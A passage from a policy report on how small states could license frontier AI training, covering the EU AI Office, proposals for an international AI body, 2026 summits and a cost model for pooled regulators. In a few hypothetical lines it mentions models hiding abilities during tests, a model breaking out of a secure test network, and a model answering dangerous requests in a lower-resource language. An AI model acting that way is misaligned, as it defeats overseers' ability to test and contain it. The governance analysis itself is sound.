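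Recruitment has been slow. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland, 2024, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). It seems to have reached that number only about two years later. The safety unit had no head until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). In May 2025 the Office was also still looking for a lead scientific adviser, despite dozens of applications (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). It did attract some experienced people, including one from Google and one from the British institute (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

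The Office can also use outside experts. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. By then the Office had appointed its scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The EU's cybersecurity agency gives technical support, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model.

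Christoph doubts that many independent evaluators can assess a frontier model, so the Office may struggle to find qualified ones even when it has the money. The Office also needs senior staff who can check the evaluators' work, as the Emirati nuclear regulator had.

### Whether the Office is too weak

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people at the Office work on enforcement. That figure matches the size of the compliance unit alone, so it probably leaves out the safety unit. Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Pour Demain, a think tank whose work Christoph cites, recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

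In reply, the Commission points to its existing technical staff and its plans to hire more. It has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, though these still depend on the EU budget. If all of them went to the two enforcement units, the total would rise from 72 to 110. The units would still be 50 posts short of Pour Demain's target, with three years left to fill them.

Political pressure may limit the Office more than a lack of staff. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Leicht, whose doubts about regulating from outside the frontier Schwab and colleagues summarise, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile for similar reasons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledges the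 American opposition but says the EU will keep enforcing its rules.

The Google fine is some evidence for Virkkunen's claim, since the Commission announced it despite the threat of retaliation. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence, because asking for documents carries little risk for the Commission. An order to withdraw an American model would be a much harder test of the claim.

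The Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, but the Office is less independent than that because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI. A commissioner could fear that a large fine would disrupt a trade deal, or that strict rules would hurt a European developer. States that pool AI licensing could reduce this risk by creating a separate agency whose head they could not dismiss over an unwelcome decision.

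### The authorities the member states had to name

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify some high-risk systems.

A month after the deadline for naming market surveillance authorities, only seven of the 27 states had told the Commission their choice. France, Germany and Italy were among those that had not. The AI Board, where the states coordinate their work, postponed its September meeting because most members were behind schedule, ECO News reported. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had grown to eight, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The Commission marked three of these as awaiting a final national decision.

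In a broader count in June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine states had named both kinds of authority and twelve had named one or had a proposal or announcement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither, though some may have done so since.

Even some of the nine were not fully ready. Denmark, which is in the institute's count, passed its law in time for the 2025 deadline. But it had not yet named a national supervisor for the new transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes when they took effect in August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

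A shortage of money cannot fully explain the delays, because Austria and Belgium are richer than Cyprus and Lithuania, which were both among the nine. The number of authorities doesn't explain them either, because Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications and Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, yet both met the deadline for naming a market surveillance authority. Domestic politics and crowded parliamentary timetables may matter more.

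Most states gave the work to existing regulators. In July 2025 only Poland and Spain had proposed a new body, according to Cullen International's *Few EU countries have yet designated authorities to enforce new EU rules* (2025). Using an existing regulator saves money, but a telecoms regulator with a new AI mandate still needs people who understand AI. The Act requires each authority to have adequate money, staff and equipment, and each state to report to the Commission on these resources. No totals seem to have been published, so it's hard to tell how many authorities have hired anyone for the job. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists limited capacity among the problems in national enforcement.

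The July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU justified the postponement partly on the grounds that national authorities were set up late and partly on the grounds that technical standards were missing. The Commission's power over general-purpose models still began on the date that legislators had set in 2024.

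Ten months after the deadline, two-thirds of the EU's members still hadn't named both authorities, even though they are mostly rich, they have long experience of applying common rules, and the Commission can take them to court if they don't comply. A licensing treaty that made every party build its own regulator would probably run into worse delays.

### What small members gain, and why the EU could offer it

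A small member state does not need its own model testers or a team to negotiate with OpenAI, and it does not have to face American retaliation alone for fining an American company. It still supervises how its employers, hospitals and banks use AI, and it has to notice when a local problem comes from a model that the AI Office supervises. It can consult the scientific panel, but it may have to pay the experts' fees at the Commission's rate.

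The EU could centralise this work because its members had already given it the necessary powers, as was also the case when it created its aviation safety agency. An EU regulation applies in every member state without a vote in each national parliament. If a developer challenges a fine, the EU's courts issue a ruling that holds across the Union. A group of states without a common legislature or court would need a treaty to establish equivalent powers, which could take years to negotiate.

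The EU also pays the Office's staff from a common budget, so a member state can't easily weaken the Office by postponing its dues, as members of the regional aviation bodies can. But new posts have to compete with everything else the EU funds, which is one reason the Office is still small.

Europe's large market gives the Office its power over foreign companies. The Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer that refused to cooperate could lose its European customers. Five small states with a joint regulator would have much less leverage, because a developer might stop selling there rather than hand over its source code. A treaty could help them by obliging the developer's home state to enforce their requests.

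The EU's power over market access also gives it less control over training than over sales. If a company trained a dangerous model in a European data centre and used it only internally, the Office might have no clear authority over the model.

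## Proposals for an international body that would monitor AI firms for states

Most groups of states lack the EU's common legislature, court and large market. They might rely on a body like the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. It would certify states, and it would also examine companies for any government that lacked the staff to do so. Nobody has created this organization, so any judgement of it rests on the plan and the record of similar bodies.

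### Who would examine firms and who would punish them

Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization's assessors should look at results as well as laws and enforcement when they certify a state, as the Financial Action Task Force does. That body sets international rules against money laundering and assesses countries on eleven outcomes that the rules should produce. An outcome for AI might be that no company in the country starts a large training run without a licence. Assessing outcomes would avoid some of the weakness of ICAO's audits, in which a regulator can gain points for a well-written manual.

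The organization would monitor AI firms as a separate service that states could choose to use. If a company asked a small state for a licence to train a model in a data centre there, the state could pass the application to the organization, whose staff would review the plan, test the model and inspect the site. If they found that the company had not protected the model's weights against theft, they would report this to the government, which could refuse or suspend the licence under its own law. The organization itself could not fine the company or stop the training.

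The state would risk its certificate if it ignored the report. Trager and colleagues say that a state using the service would fully comply only if the monitoring were credibly linked to the state's enforcement, so that the state dealt with failures promptly. The organization would also lend experts to states that wanted their own regulator, much as ICAO arranged for Kyrgyzstan.

The plan suggests that certifying a state might cost less if the organization already monitored its firms. This would create a conflict of interest, because the assessors would be judging their own colleagues' work. If the monitoring staff had missed a dangerous model, the assessors would have to admit that failure to give the state a lower rating. The plan assigns certification and monitoring to different parts of the organization, which reduces the conflict, but an outside auditor would be safer.

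### What a state would save

Trager and colleagues claim that states using the service would not have to set up a technical monitoring agency, keep its skills up to date as the standards changed, or pay for its computer security. Some could also enter the international AI market sooner, because they would not have to train their own inspectors first.

The plan does not estimate these savings, but an invented example shows how they depend on the number of states that take part. Suppose a national monitoring agency costs $12 million to set up and $9 million a year to run, or $57 million over the first five years. An international service costs $60 million to set up and $40 million a year to run, or $260 million over the same period. If twenty states share it equally, each pays $13 million. If only four do, each pays $65 million, more than its own agency would cost. Because states could choose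 whether to use the service, its founders would probably need commitments from a minimum number of them before hiring anyone.

An agency that reviews training plans has to protect them from foreign intelligence services, and a small state may find that harder than the review itself. If the international body kept the plans and sent the government only its findings, the state would have much less to protect.

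Other countries may also find an outside inspector more convincing than a state's inspection of its own firms. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company. A sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the elevator would not reassure many passengers.

### Trade limits on states without a certificate

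Under the plan, a state would also have to restrict trade with uncertified states to keep its own certificate. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack make the ban on importing AI goods from uncertified states one of the standards for certification, and say a ban on selling those states specialised chips could be another.

Under this plan, punishment would be the default because the trade laws would already be in place, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change them. When a country breaks an ordinary treaty, the other members have to agree to punish it, and each would rather leave the burden to others. However, few governments may accept such strict terms at the start. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a state with a large market left, others might drop their bans too.

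The plan describes the import ban in more than one way, and the difference matters to poorer countries. In one version, any AI used in developing a product must have been trained in a certified state. A Kenyan software company that built its product on an American model could then export it even if Kenya had no certificate, provided the United States had one. In another version, every state in the product's supply chain must be certified, so the same company would lose its export markets if Kenya had no certificate.

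Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Customs officers can't easily tell which model helped to design the goods they inspect, and much software never passes through customs. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and that export rules would have to change to deal with it. Chips are easier to control, at least when companies ship them in large numbers to a data centre.

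### Inspectors who learn technical secrets

To judge a model, inspectors may have to see the developer's algorithms, data methods and training settings. Inspectors could leak this information, deliberately or by accident, and spies could steal the international body's files. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

The main safeguard against leaks in these proposals is to keep international inspectors away from the most advanced firms. The United States and China would each examine their own developers. The international organization would certify those two regulators without entering the laboratories, so it would learn less that could be leaked.

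The organization would still need technical knowledge to write good standards, though often not developers' secrets. Suppose the best models needed 10²⁶ operations last year to reach a certain score on a set of tests, and this year a model reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁵. Developers have become four times as efficient, so the organization could cut its computing threshold to a quarter of its previous level. It would need the scores and the amounts of computing, but not the algorithms behind the improvement. Inspectors also don't need to know how a model was trained to test whether it will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack.

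If a standard depended on secrets, the organization could handle them the way the IAEA handles intelligence from its members. The agency shows such material to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. Some states brief only the director general and a handful of others. A state could also recommend an AI standard without explaining the discovery behind it, but other states would then have less reason to accept the standard. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

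### Developers whose home states refuse access

If the monitoring body were kept out of American and Chinese laboratories, its staff would have little experience with the best models. It would serve states without a frontier developer, so its staff would mostly see data centres, weaker models and products built on other companies' work. They might then have to judge a frontier training run when an American company first rented computers in one of those states.

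An AI company's home government could make it impossible for an international body to monitor the company for other states. The state hosting a data centre would have authority over it, but the company's training plans, earlier test results and engineers might all be in California. If the American government regarded the plans, the results or the engineers' knowledge as strategic secrets, it could forbid the company to share them. The IAEA's inspectors face a similar limit, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to have their declarations verified.

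Trager and colleagues suggest that certified states could apply pressure by making access to their markets or chips conditional on letting the organization, or another leading state, monitor the firm directly. They call this optional and expect it to be controversial, because it would apply one country's rules inside another. It might also make certification less attractive, since a certificate alone would no longer guarantee market access.

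More simply, a small host state could use its own law to refuse any licence for which the organization had not seen the necessary files. The company would then have to persuade its home government or train elsewhere. The host would lose some business, but it wouldn't have to approve a project that nobody had examined on its behalf.

Who sits on the governing board would affect how much the leading states trust the organization. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI that would also give seats to states without a frontier developer. They doubt that the organization should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on nuclear weapons or aviation. It could instead be an independent non-profit, like the one that manages internet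 domain names.

### Findings that a state cannot judge or does not act on

A government with no technical staff may not know what to do with a report. If the inspectors write that a model sometimes hides its abilities during tests, an official has to decide whether that justifies stopping a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer will send its own experts to say the finding is exaggerated. The official may well wait, as Malta did when RINA recommended suspending the *Erika*'s manager.

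The threat of losing certification is a slow remedy for this kind of delay. The organization would have to notice that the state had not acted, give it time to explain, and then persuade the board to punish it, by which time the training run could be over.

A treaty could make the organization's urgent findings take effect automatically. For example, the law could suspend a licence ten days after a serious finding unless the responsible minister publishes a reason for keeping it in force. The minister would still have the final say, but the project would stop if the minister did nothing. The organization's report would also have to be usable by non-engineers. It could name the licence condition the company had broken and the steps the company must take before resuming.

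Automatic suspension would move some of the dispute into the courts. A developer could sue the state, which would then have to defend a technical finding that its officials could not explain. The organization's inspectors would need to testify, perhaps in a closed hearing to protect trade secrets. Inspectors of international bodies often have immunity from national courts, so the treaty's drafters would have to provide for this testimony in advance.

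### Whether certification would shut out poorer states

States with the fewest regulators are the most likely to fail certification, and they would then lose access to chips that their universities and hospitals might need. Trager and colleagues think the monitoring service would help, because a poor state could use it to obtain a certificate without building its own agency. They also want the organization, or a separate body, to help spread safe AI technology and its benefits.

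Governments were worried about this kind of exclusion when they met at the UN in September 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week, compared with three in 2017. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from countries outside the Western AI powers and China. The quoted remarks are about AI rules in general, and none concerns certification.

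Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" that let a few countries or companies control the technology. A certificate that a state needed in order to buy chips could easily become a form of gatekeeping. The risk would be greatest if the states that already had frontier developers also wrote the standards and chose the assessors.

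Several governments asked for a part in making the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have the opportunity to shape them. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa should have that opportunity and linked AI to the continent's minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, mentioned cobalt and supported a fund to build AI capacity. Minerals give such countries something to bargain with, though the owners of mines and refineries may have more control over the minerals than the governments do.

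Other speakers objected to regulation itself. Speaking for Nigeria's president, Vice President Kashim Shettima refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia". President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI preemptively. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop models according to its own priorities. A monitoring service would not help a government that held Milei's view, since it would be uncertified by choice. The trade limits are meant for such governments, but they would be equally harsh on a state that wanted to comply but could not.

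The organization could reduce the harm by giving states a provisional certificate as soon as they signed up for monitoring. It could also limit the chip ban to orders large enough to train a dangerous model, so that a hospital could still buy a few dozen chips from abroad. Neither step would resolve the complaint about who writes the rules, which would require giving states seats and votes.

### What governments have offered since

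On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that contains parts of the same idea. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports support from 22 leaders from 20 countries, and *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists their names. Two are Finnish, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside countries such as Germany and Canada, so support for strict testing extended beyond the West.

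*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list of signatories had grown to 21 countries by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, the signatories had no authority over most frontier developers.

The leaders called for mandatory testing of models before companies deploy them. The evaluators would need enough access to assess the risks. The leaders wanted countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability levels. Such an institution would resemble the International AI Organization. But the leaders did not mention certificates, trade limits or monitoring firms on request,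 and they offered no money, staff or timetable.

On 9 November, the heads of nine companies joined nine heads of state or government in signing a declaration, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included France, Britain and Japan, which had not been on the September list, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

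The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection that could include test protocols, tools and results. They also thought the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing institutes, could help make methods and results easier for other countries to use. A small regulator could save time by using a tested protocol instead of inventing one, but it would still need people and computers to run the test. A public collection would also probably leave out the most sensitive results, such as those on biological weapons.

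The developers' promise of access is weak because it commits them to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. A company could refuse a small state's request and still claim to have kept its promise. The developers' promise to maintain ways of shutting down models, including during training, would be more useful to a licensing authority, which could make it a licence condition.

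Barbados and the UN then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November that focused on the gap in countries' capacity. More than 250 people attended, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries to put the rules into practice. Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year but was due to leave office at the end of December, so a successor would have to keep pressing them to do so.

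The summit also produced a Call to Action that urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. These proposals could eventually pay for regulators, but they mostly concern the ability to build and use AI. A shared pool with more than 1,000 advanced chips would even add to regulators' work, because its operator would need a licence under Trager and colleagues' proposal.

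Two remarks at the summit bear on how a small state could enforce its decisions. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. Trager and colleagues would also use market access to put pressure on states. Mottley wanted every sale of an AI model to include the buyer's right to cut it off in an emergency. An official could use that right without being able to test the model, but it would only stop people in Barbados from using the model and would not prevent a dangerous training run abroad.

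The day before the summit, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel advised countries to use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, depending on their needs and resources. The panel found that data received the least investment, although it was the investment countries could reuse most. According to allAfrica, the panel also recommended that countries test AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them.

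A small state could test models in its own languages better than a foreign laboratory could. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a Caribbean creole. If Barbados found such a fault, the regulator in the developer's home country would need to know about it. A state that depended on others for most of its testing could therefore give them something useful in return. However, language skills alone would not enable testers to judge whether a new model was dangerous during training.

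| Initiative | Testing | Staff or training | Money | Present form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | On request | Experts on loan and help in building a regulator | No budget | A research proposal |
| September call | Access to evaluation as a goal | Access to expertise as a goal | None offered | A political appeal |
| Paris Declaration | Shared methods and some results | None promised | None promised | A voluntary commitment |
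| Bridgetown summit | Common approaches as a subject for talks | Capacity-building as a goal | A proposed fund | A call to begin talks |
| UN scientific panel | Advice on testing in local languages | Advice | None | A published brief |

A regulator that received a licence application today could not get a model tested through any of the proposed bodies and would have to rely on tests others have already carried out. Jahangir and Hendrix report that governments had planned more talks for 2027, including a UN dialogue in New York in May and a summit in Geneva in June.

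### Reports by independent evaluators

Outside groups have tested frontier models before. In 2023 Trager and colleagues reported that the Alignment Research Center, a research group, had recently evaluated Anthropic and OpenAI systems. Both companies have since signed the Paris Declaration, which includes a qualified promise to support independent evaluators.

A state without testers could use reports of this kind in its licensing decisions at almost no cost if the evaluators published them or the developer shared them. An evaluator trusted by the developer's home government might also get access that a foreign inspector could not.

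An independent evaluator cannot order a developer to change a model. A foreign regulator cannot tell the evaluator what to examine, and the developer might make the evaluator omit from its report the confidential details that the regulator most needed. The report could also arrive too late if the regulator had to decide on a licence within sixty days.

A licensing treaty could make this testing serve states by requiring every developer above the computing threshold to admit evaluators whom the treaty body chose and paid. It could also require the evaluators to give regulators a full, confidential report.

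An international body would still be limited by the number of people able to do the work. If one group tested most of the leading models, regulators everywhere could repeat its mistakes. A small group also could not answer detailed questions from dozens of governments while still testing models, so states would probably have to agree on one set of questions and send them through a single office.

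## What the cases share, where they differ, and how one state could divide the work

A government that had to start licensing frontier AI would need to borrow arrangements from other fields. The table compares six existing systems with the proposed International AI Organization.

| Case | Technical work | Legally responsible | Who pays | Who checks the checker | How long it took | What went wrong |
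|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits and assistance | National inspectors | Each state | Each state, with help from ICAO and donors | ICAO, the EU and the United States | About 2 years to fix Kyrgyzstan's urgent faults, nearly 20 to end its EU ban | States wrote rules and did not enforce them |
| Regional aviation bodies | Shared inspectors and advisers | Each state, with an exception in EU law | Members, users and donors | ICAO, if the body volunteers | 9 years to open the Pacific office | Unpaid dues, weak powers |
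| Basel banking rules | National supervisors, and some banks' own models | National supervisors | Each country | IMF and World Bank, if the country agrees | After 11 years, non-members had adopted 3.5 of Basel II's 10 parts on average | Some rules existed mainly on paper |
| Ship registers | Private classification societies | Flag state | Shipowners | Flag state, IMO and foreign port inspectors | Several years for Panama to regain its ranking | RINA certified the corroded *Erika*, and Malta did not act on a warning |
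| Emirati nuclear regulator | Its own staff, outside firms and the Korean regulator | The Emirati regulator | The government, then mostly the plant's operator | IAEA missions, on request | 10 years from founding law to first operating licence | The operator was not ready on time |
| EU AI Office | Its own staff and outside experts | European Commission, for the models | EU budget | EU courts | 2 years from the Act to enforcement powers | Few staff, little control over training |
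| International AI Organization | International inspectors | Each state | Undecided | A separate branch of the same body | Nobody has created it | Untested; developers' home states could refuse access |

### Patterns and exceptions

Governments, including rich ones, hand over technical work much more readily than legal responsibility. Australia's maritime authority, AMSA, calls itself a small regulator in *How flag State administration works in Australia*. It has classification societies approve ship plans, survey ships and certify them, but it must still ensure that the ships comply with the law. Legal responsibility moves only where a treaty or EU law explicitly transfers it, as with leased aircraft and the EU's supervision of AI models.

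Delegation worked best where the responsible government could question the delegated work and was willing to act on it. The Emirates could question the work, while Malta was unwilling to act on it. A small state can also dismiss a contractor. By June 2024 the Marshall Islands had removed the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping from its list of approved classification societies, according to the country's Maritime Administrator in *Organizations Acting on Behalf of the Republic of the Marshall Islands* (2024).

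In most of the cases, states wrote rules long before they could enforce them. The Emirates is a partial exception, because it licensed four reactors before it had finished its detailed rules on fines. Having a real applicant and a construction schedule probably did more to build its capacity than a complete set of regulations would have.

Membership dues were the least reliable source of money. *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025) examined Africa's regional aviation bodies for an EU-funded project. It found that the Central African body, ASSA-AC, had collected only 10 percent of what its member states owed and half of its subsidy from the regional economic community. The southern African body, SASO, got 60 percent of its money from donors and other outside sources. Licence fees are steadier, but they can leave a regulator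 dependent on one company, as in the Emirates.

Outside pressure helped when it affected trade. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. Port inspections and airline bans fit that finding, though Angola is an exception. Kyrgyzstan needed foreign experts as well as a ban, so a treaty that relied on exclusion alone would probably not improve the weakest regulators.

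### Which functions to keep, pool or delegate

A state has to pass its own licensing law, but neighbours can draft it together, as aviation regulators do through their regional bodies. Members may still ignore the draft. Konzali and colleagues found that one of southern Africa's leading aviation states had not aligned its rules with SASO's model rules. A pool can make binding law only if its members have already given it that power. The members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union have done so, so its regulations apply directly in each of them.

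The state should also keep the job of finding out who needs a licence. Its officials can see requests for building permits and grid connections, whereas the EU's AI Office depends largely on developers to report that they have passed the computing threshold. Neighbouring states could still share a register of chips. The cases give only weak support for leaving this job with the state, because an airline or a nuclear power station can hardly operate unnoticed.

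Outsiders can do most of the work of reviewing applications, as they did in the Emirates, if the regulator's own experts plan the work and check the drafts. A small AI regulator would need at least two such experts, since one might resign during a review.

Model testing is the clearest candidate for pooling, and EU members already share the AI Office for this. A state without such a pool can delegate the tests to a foreign institute or a private evaluator. The regulator should choose and pay the evaluator, to avoid the conflict of interest in the *Erika* case.

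Site inspection is also worth pooling, especially when one company operates in several member states, like the air traffic agency that the African body AAMAC supervises. Konzali and colleagues recommend that other regional bodies start with joint inspections led by the national authority, and take over whole inspections once their members trust them.

Shared inspectors need protection from their own governments. BAGASOO, one of the West African aviation bodies, has an agreement that treats a lent inspector as a BAGASOO official for the length of the job and bars the inspector from taking instructions from anyone else. A pool of AI inspectors could adopt the same rule and also keep the host country's nationals off the team that judges its application.

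For monitoring, the pool should collect incident reports from every member, because a fault in one model may recur in another, as faults did among the *Erika*'s sister ships. The host state should receive the same reports immediately so it can act on them. The law would have to define what counts as an incident. A comment on the IMO's draft agreement for classification societies called it unrealistic to expect the societies to report "any failures" as soon as possible.

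Enforcement should normally stay with the state, because only its courts and police can seal a server hall or collect a fine. Malta's inaction shows the risk of leaving enforcement to the state. A pool could take it over only if a treaty gave it powers like the European Commission's.

### Where AI differs from the other industries

The Emirati nuclear regulator supervises only one power station, but it will have work for decades. Barakah supplies a quarter of the country's electricity, according to The National's *UAE's nuclear regulator ready for capacity expansion* (2026), and the licence for its first reactor lasts up to 60 years (World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*). An AI developer could finish a training run in six months and leave. The testers would have no applicant, and their skills would soon be out of date. A pool could lend them to an institute in a country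 with frontier developers and recall them when an application arrived.

A 60-year licence would make no sense for an AI model, whose tests may be out of date within a year. It would be safer to license one training run at a time and repeat the tests at set stages. Trager and colleagues consider it essential that new standards reach national regulators quickly. Aviation pools have struggled with this. AAMAC's members promised to copy its rules into national law, but only the most advanced do so. Others seem to apply the rules anyway. An AI licensing law could instead refer to a list of tests that the pool can change, so parliament would not have to vote on each new one.

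Secrecy would make it harder to reuse another country's review. A regulator in a developer's home country might refuse to answer questions as detailed as those the Emirati regulator sent to Korea. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for an international AI organization, notes that states have generally been cautious about sharing information on technologies this important. The licensing law should therefore treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse a license. Otherwise, a developer could gain by keeping its worst results secret.

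Shipping and nuclear power can also harm other countries, through oil spills and radiation, but AI can do so to a greater degree. Trager and colleagues point out that thieves could copy a model, and that someone could release a biological agent far from where an AI helped to design it. The country with the data centre would collect the taxes, while people elsewhere would bear most of the risk. Other treaty parties should therefore be able to object before training starts, which is a greater say than an aviation regulator would normally give neighbouring countries.

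### An invented country with one data centre

The country and all the figures in this example are invented. The country has ten million people and no frontier developer. A foreign company wants to build one large data centre there and train a frontier model in it. The government can set up a complete regulator or share one with its neighbours.

Suppose the fixed cost of expertise, F, is $24 million a year. Half pays for 40 specialists at $300,000 each, and half for computing and secure premises. The cost of handling the one licensee, v, is another $4 million a year for site visits, legal work and incident reports. Each member of a pool also pays a coordination cost, c, of $6 million a year for secure communications, travel and a few officials who can question the pool's findings.

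cost of its own regulator = F + v = 24 + 4 = $28 million

cost in a pool of n states = F/n + v + c = 24/n + 4 + 6

The state pays v either way, so v does not affect the choice. Sharing is cheaper when F/n + c is less than F, which means:

n > F/(F − c) = 24/18 = 1.33

Two states are therefore enough, at $22 million each. A pool of two saves money whenever coordination costs less than half of F. The table gives the yearly cost for larger pools, and the cost if a third of the members stop paying and the others cover the gap.

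| Members | Cost per state ($ million) | Cost per paying state after a third stop ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 9 | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Growing from six members to twelve saves each state only $2 million, and the larger group would probably cost more to coordinate, a cost the formula doesn't include. Konzali and colleagues recommend between six and about fifteen members for an African aviation body.

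The saving in specialists matters more than the saving in money. At $28 million, the country's own regulator would cost $2.80 per inhabitant, which many governments could afford. But nine separate regulators would need 360 specialists, over three times the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, while a pool would need 40. The invented F is well below the £66 million a year that the institute receives, and a higher F would strengthen the case for sharing.

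High coordination costs could reverse the result. If the members had different licensing laws and each kept enough staff to repeat the pool's work, c might reach $20 million. Sharing would then save money only with more than six members, since 24/4 is 6. Nine members would pay $26.7 million each, barely less than the $28 million for a separate regulator.

If three of the nine members stop paying, the other six must each cover $4 million of the fixed cost instead of $2.7 million. With the original c of $6 million, each remaining member's total rises to $14 million, still half the cost of going alone. With a c of $20 million, it rises to $28 million, the same as going alone. For a pool to stay cheaper than going alone after losing a third of its payers, it must start with more than 1.5 × F/(F − c) members.

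If the six refuse to pay more, the pool's fixed budget falls from $24 million to $16 million. The pool could not absorb the cut by doing two-thirds of every test. If it dismissed a third of its specialists, it might lose everyone who could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, leaving a gap in its reports that a small state might not notice. Konzali and colleagues' model budget for a regional aviation body includes two permanent experts for most disciplines, but SASO has only one in most of the few disciplines it covers.

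The members most likely to stop paying are those without data centres. The formula compares the cost of the pool with that of a separate regulator, but these states would otherwise spend almost nothing. In the nine-member pool they pay about $8.7 million each for a service they may never use. The treaty could charge them less and recover the difference from developers. The $8 million the three defaulters owe towards the fixed cost would be a small expense for a company building a data centre worth billions. The company should pay when it applies and get no refund if the pool rejects it, so the testers lose nothing by advising refusal.

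### When the testers advise refusal

Suppose the pool survives and its testers examine a smaller version of the proposed model. They find that it can break out of a secure test network and that the developer has no convincing plan for containing the larger version, so they advise refusing the licence. But the government wants the data centre, which would bring $5 billion in investment. Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries* warns that politicians who want a financial hub may discount what adopting the Basel rules will cost their regulator and banks. A minister who wants an AI hub could discount the testers' warning in the same way.

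If the pool has only advisory powers, the minister can grant a licence against the testers' advice. AAMAC has roughly this role in air navigation: it does the technical work and makes recommendations, while each member state issues the certificate. The law could require the minister to publish reasons for rejecting the advice, which journalists and courts could then examine. However, a determined minister could hire a consultant to write those reasons.

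The advice becomes binding if national law makes the pool's approval a condition of a valid licence. The minister could still turn down a project that the testers had approved, but could not approve one they had rejected. The law could also let another treaty party ask a court to stop training that went ahead without the pool's approval. The state would keep the formal decision, which should make the arrangement easier to accept, since *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* expects states to be reluctant at first to give up decision-making authority.

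The members could go further and let the pool issue licences itself, as an EU country can ask the European aviation agency to issue its certificates. The treaty would have to say who pays if the pool makes a mistake, and national courts would have to enforce the pool's decisions.

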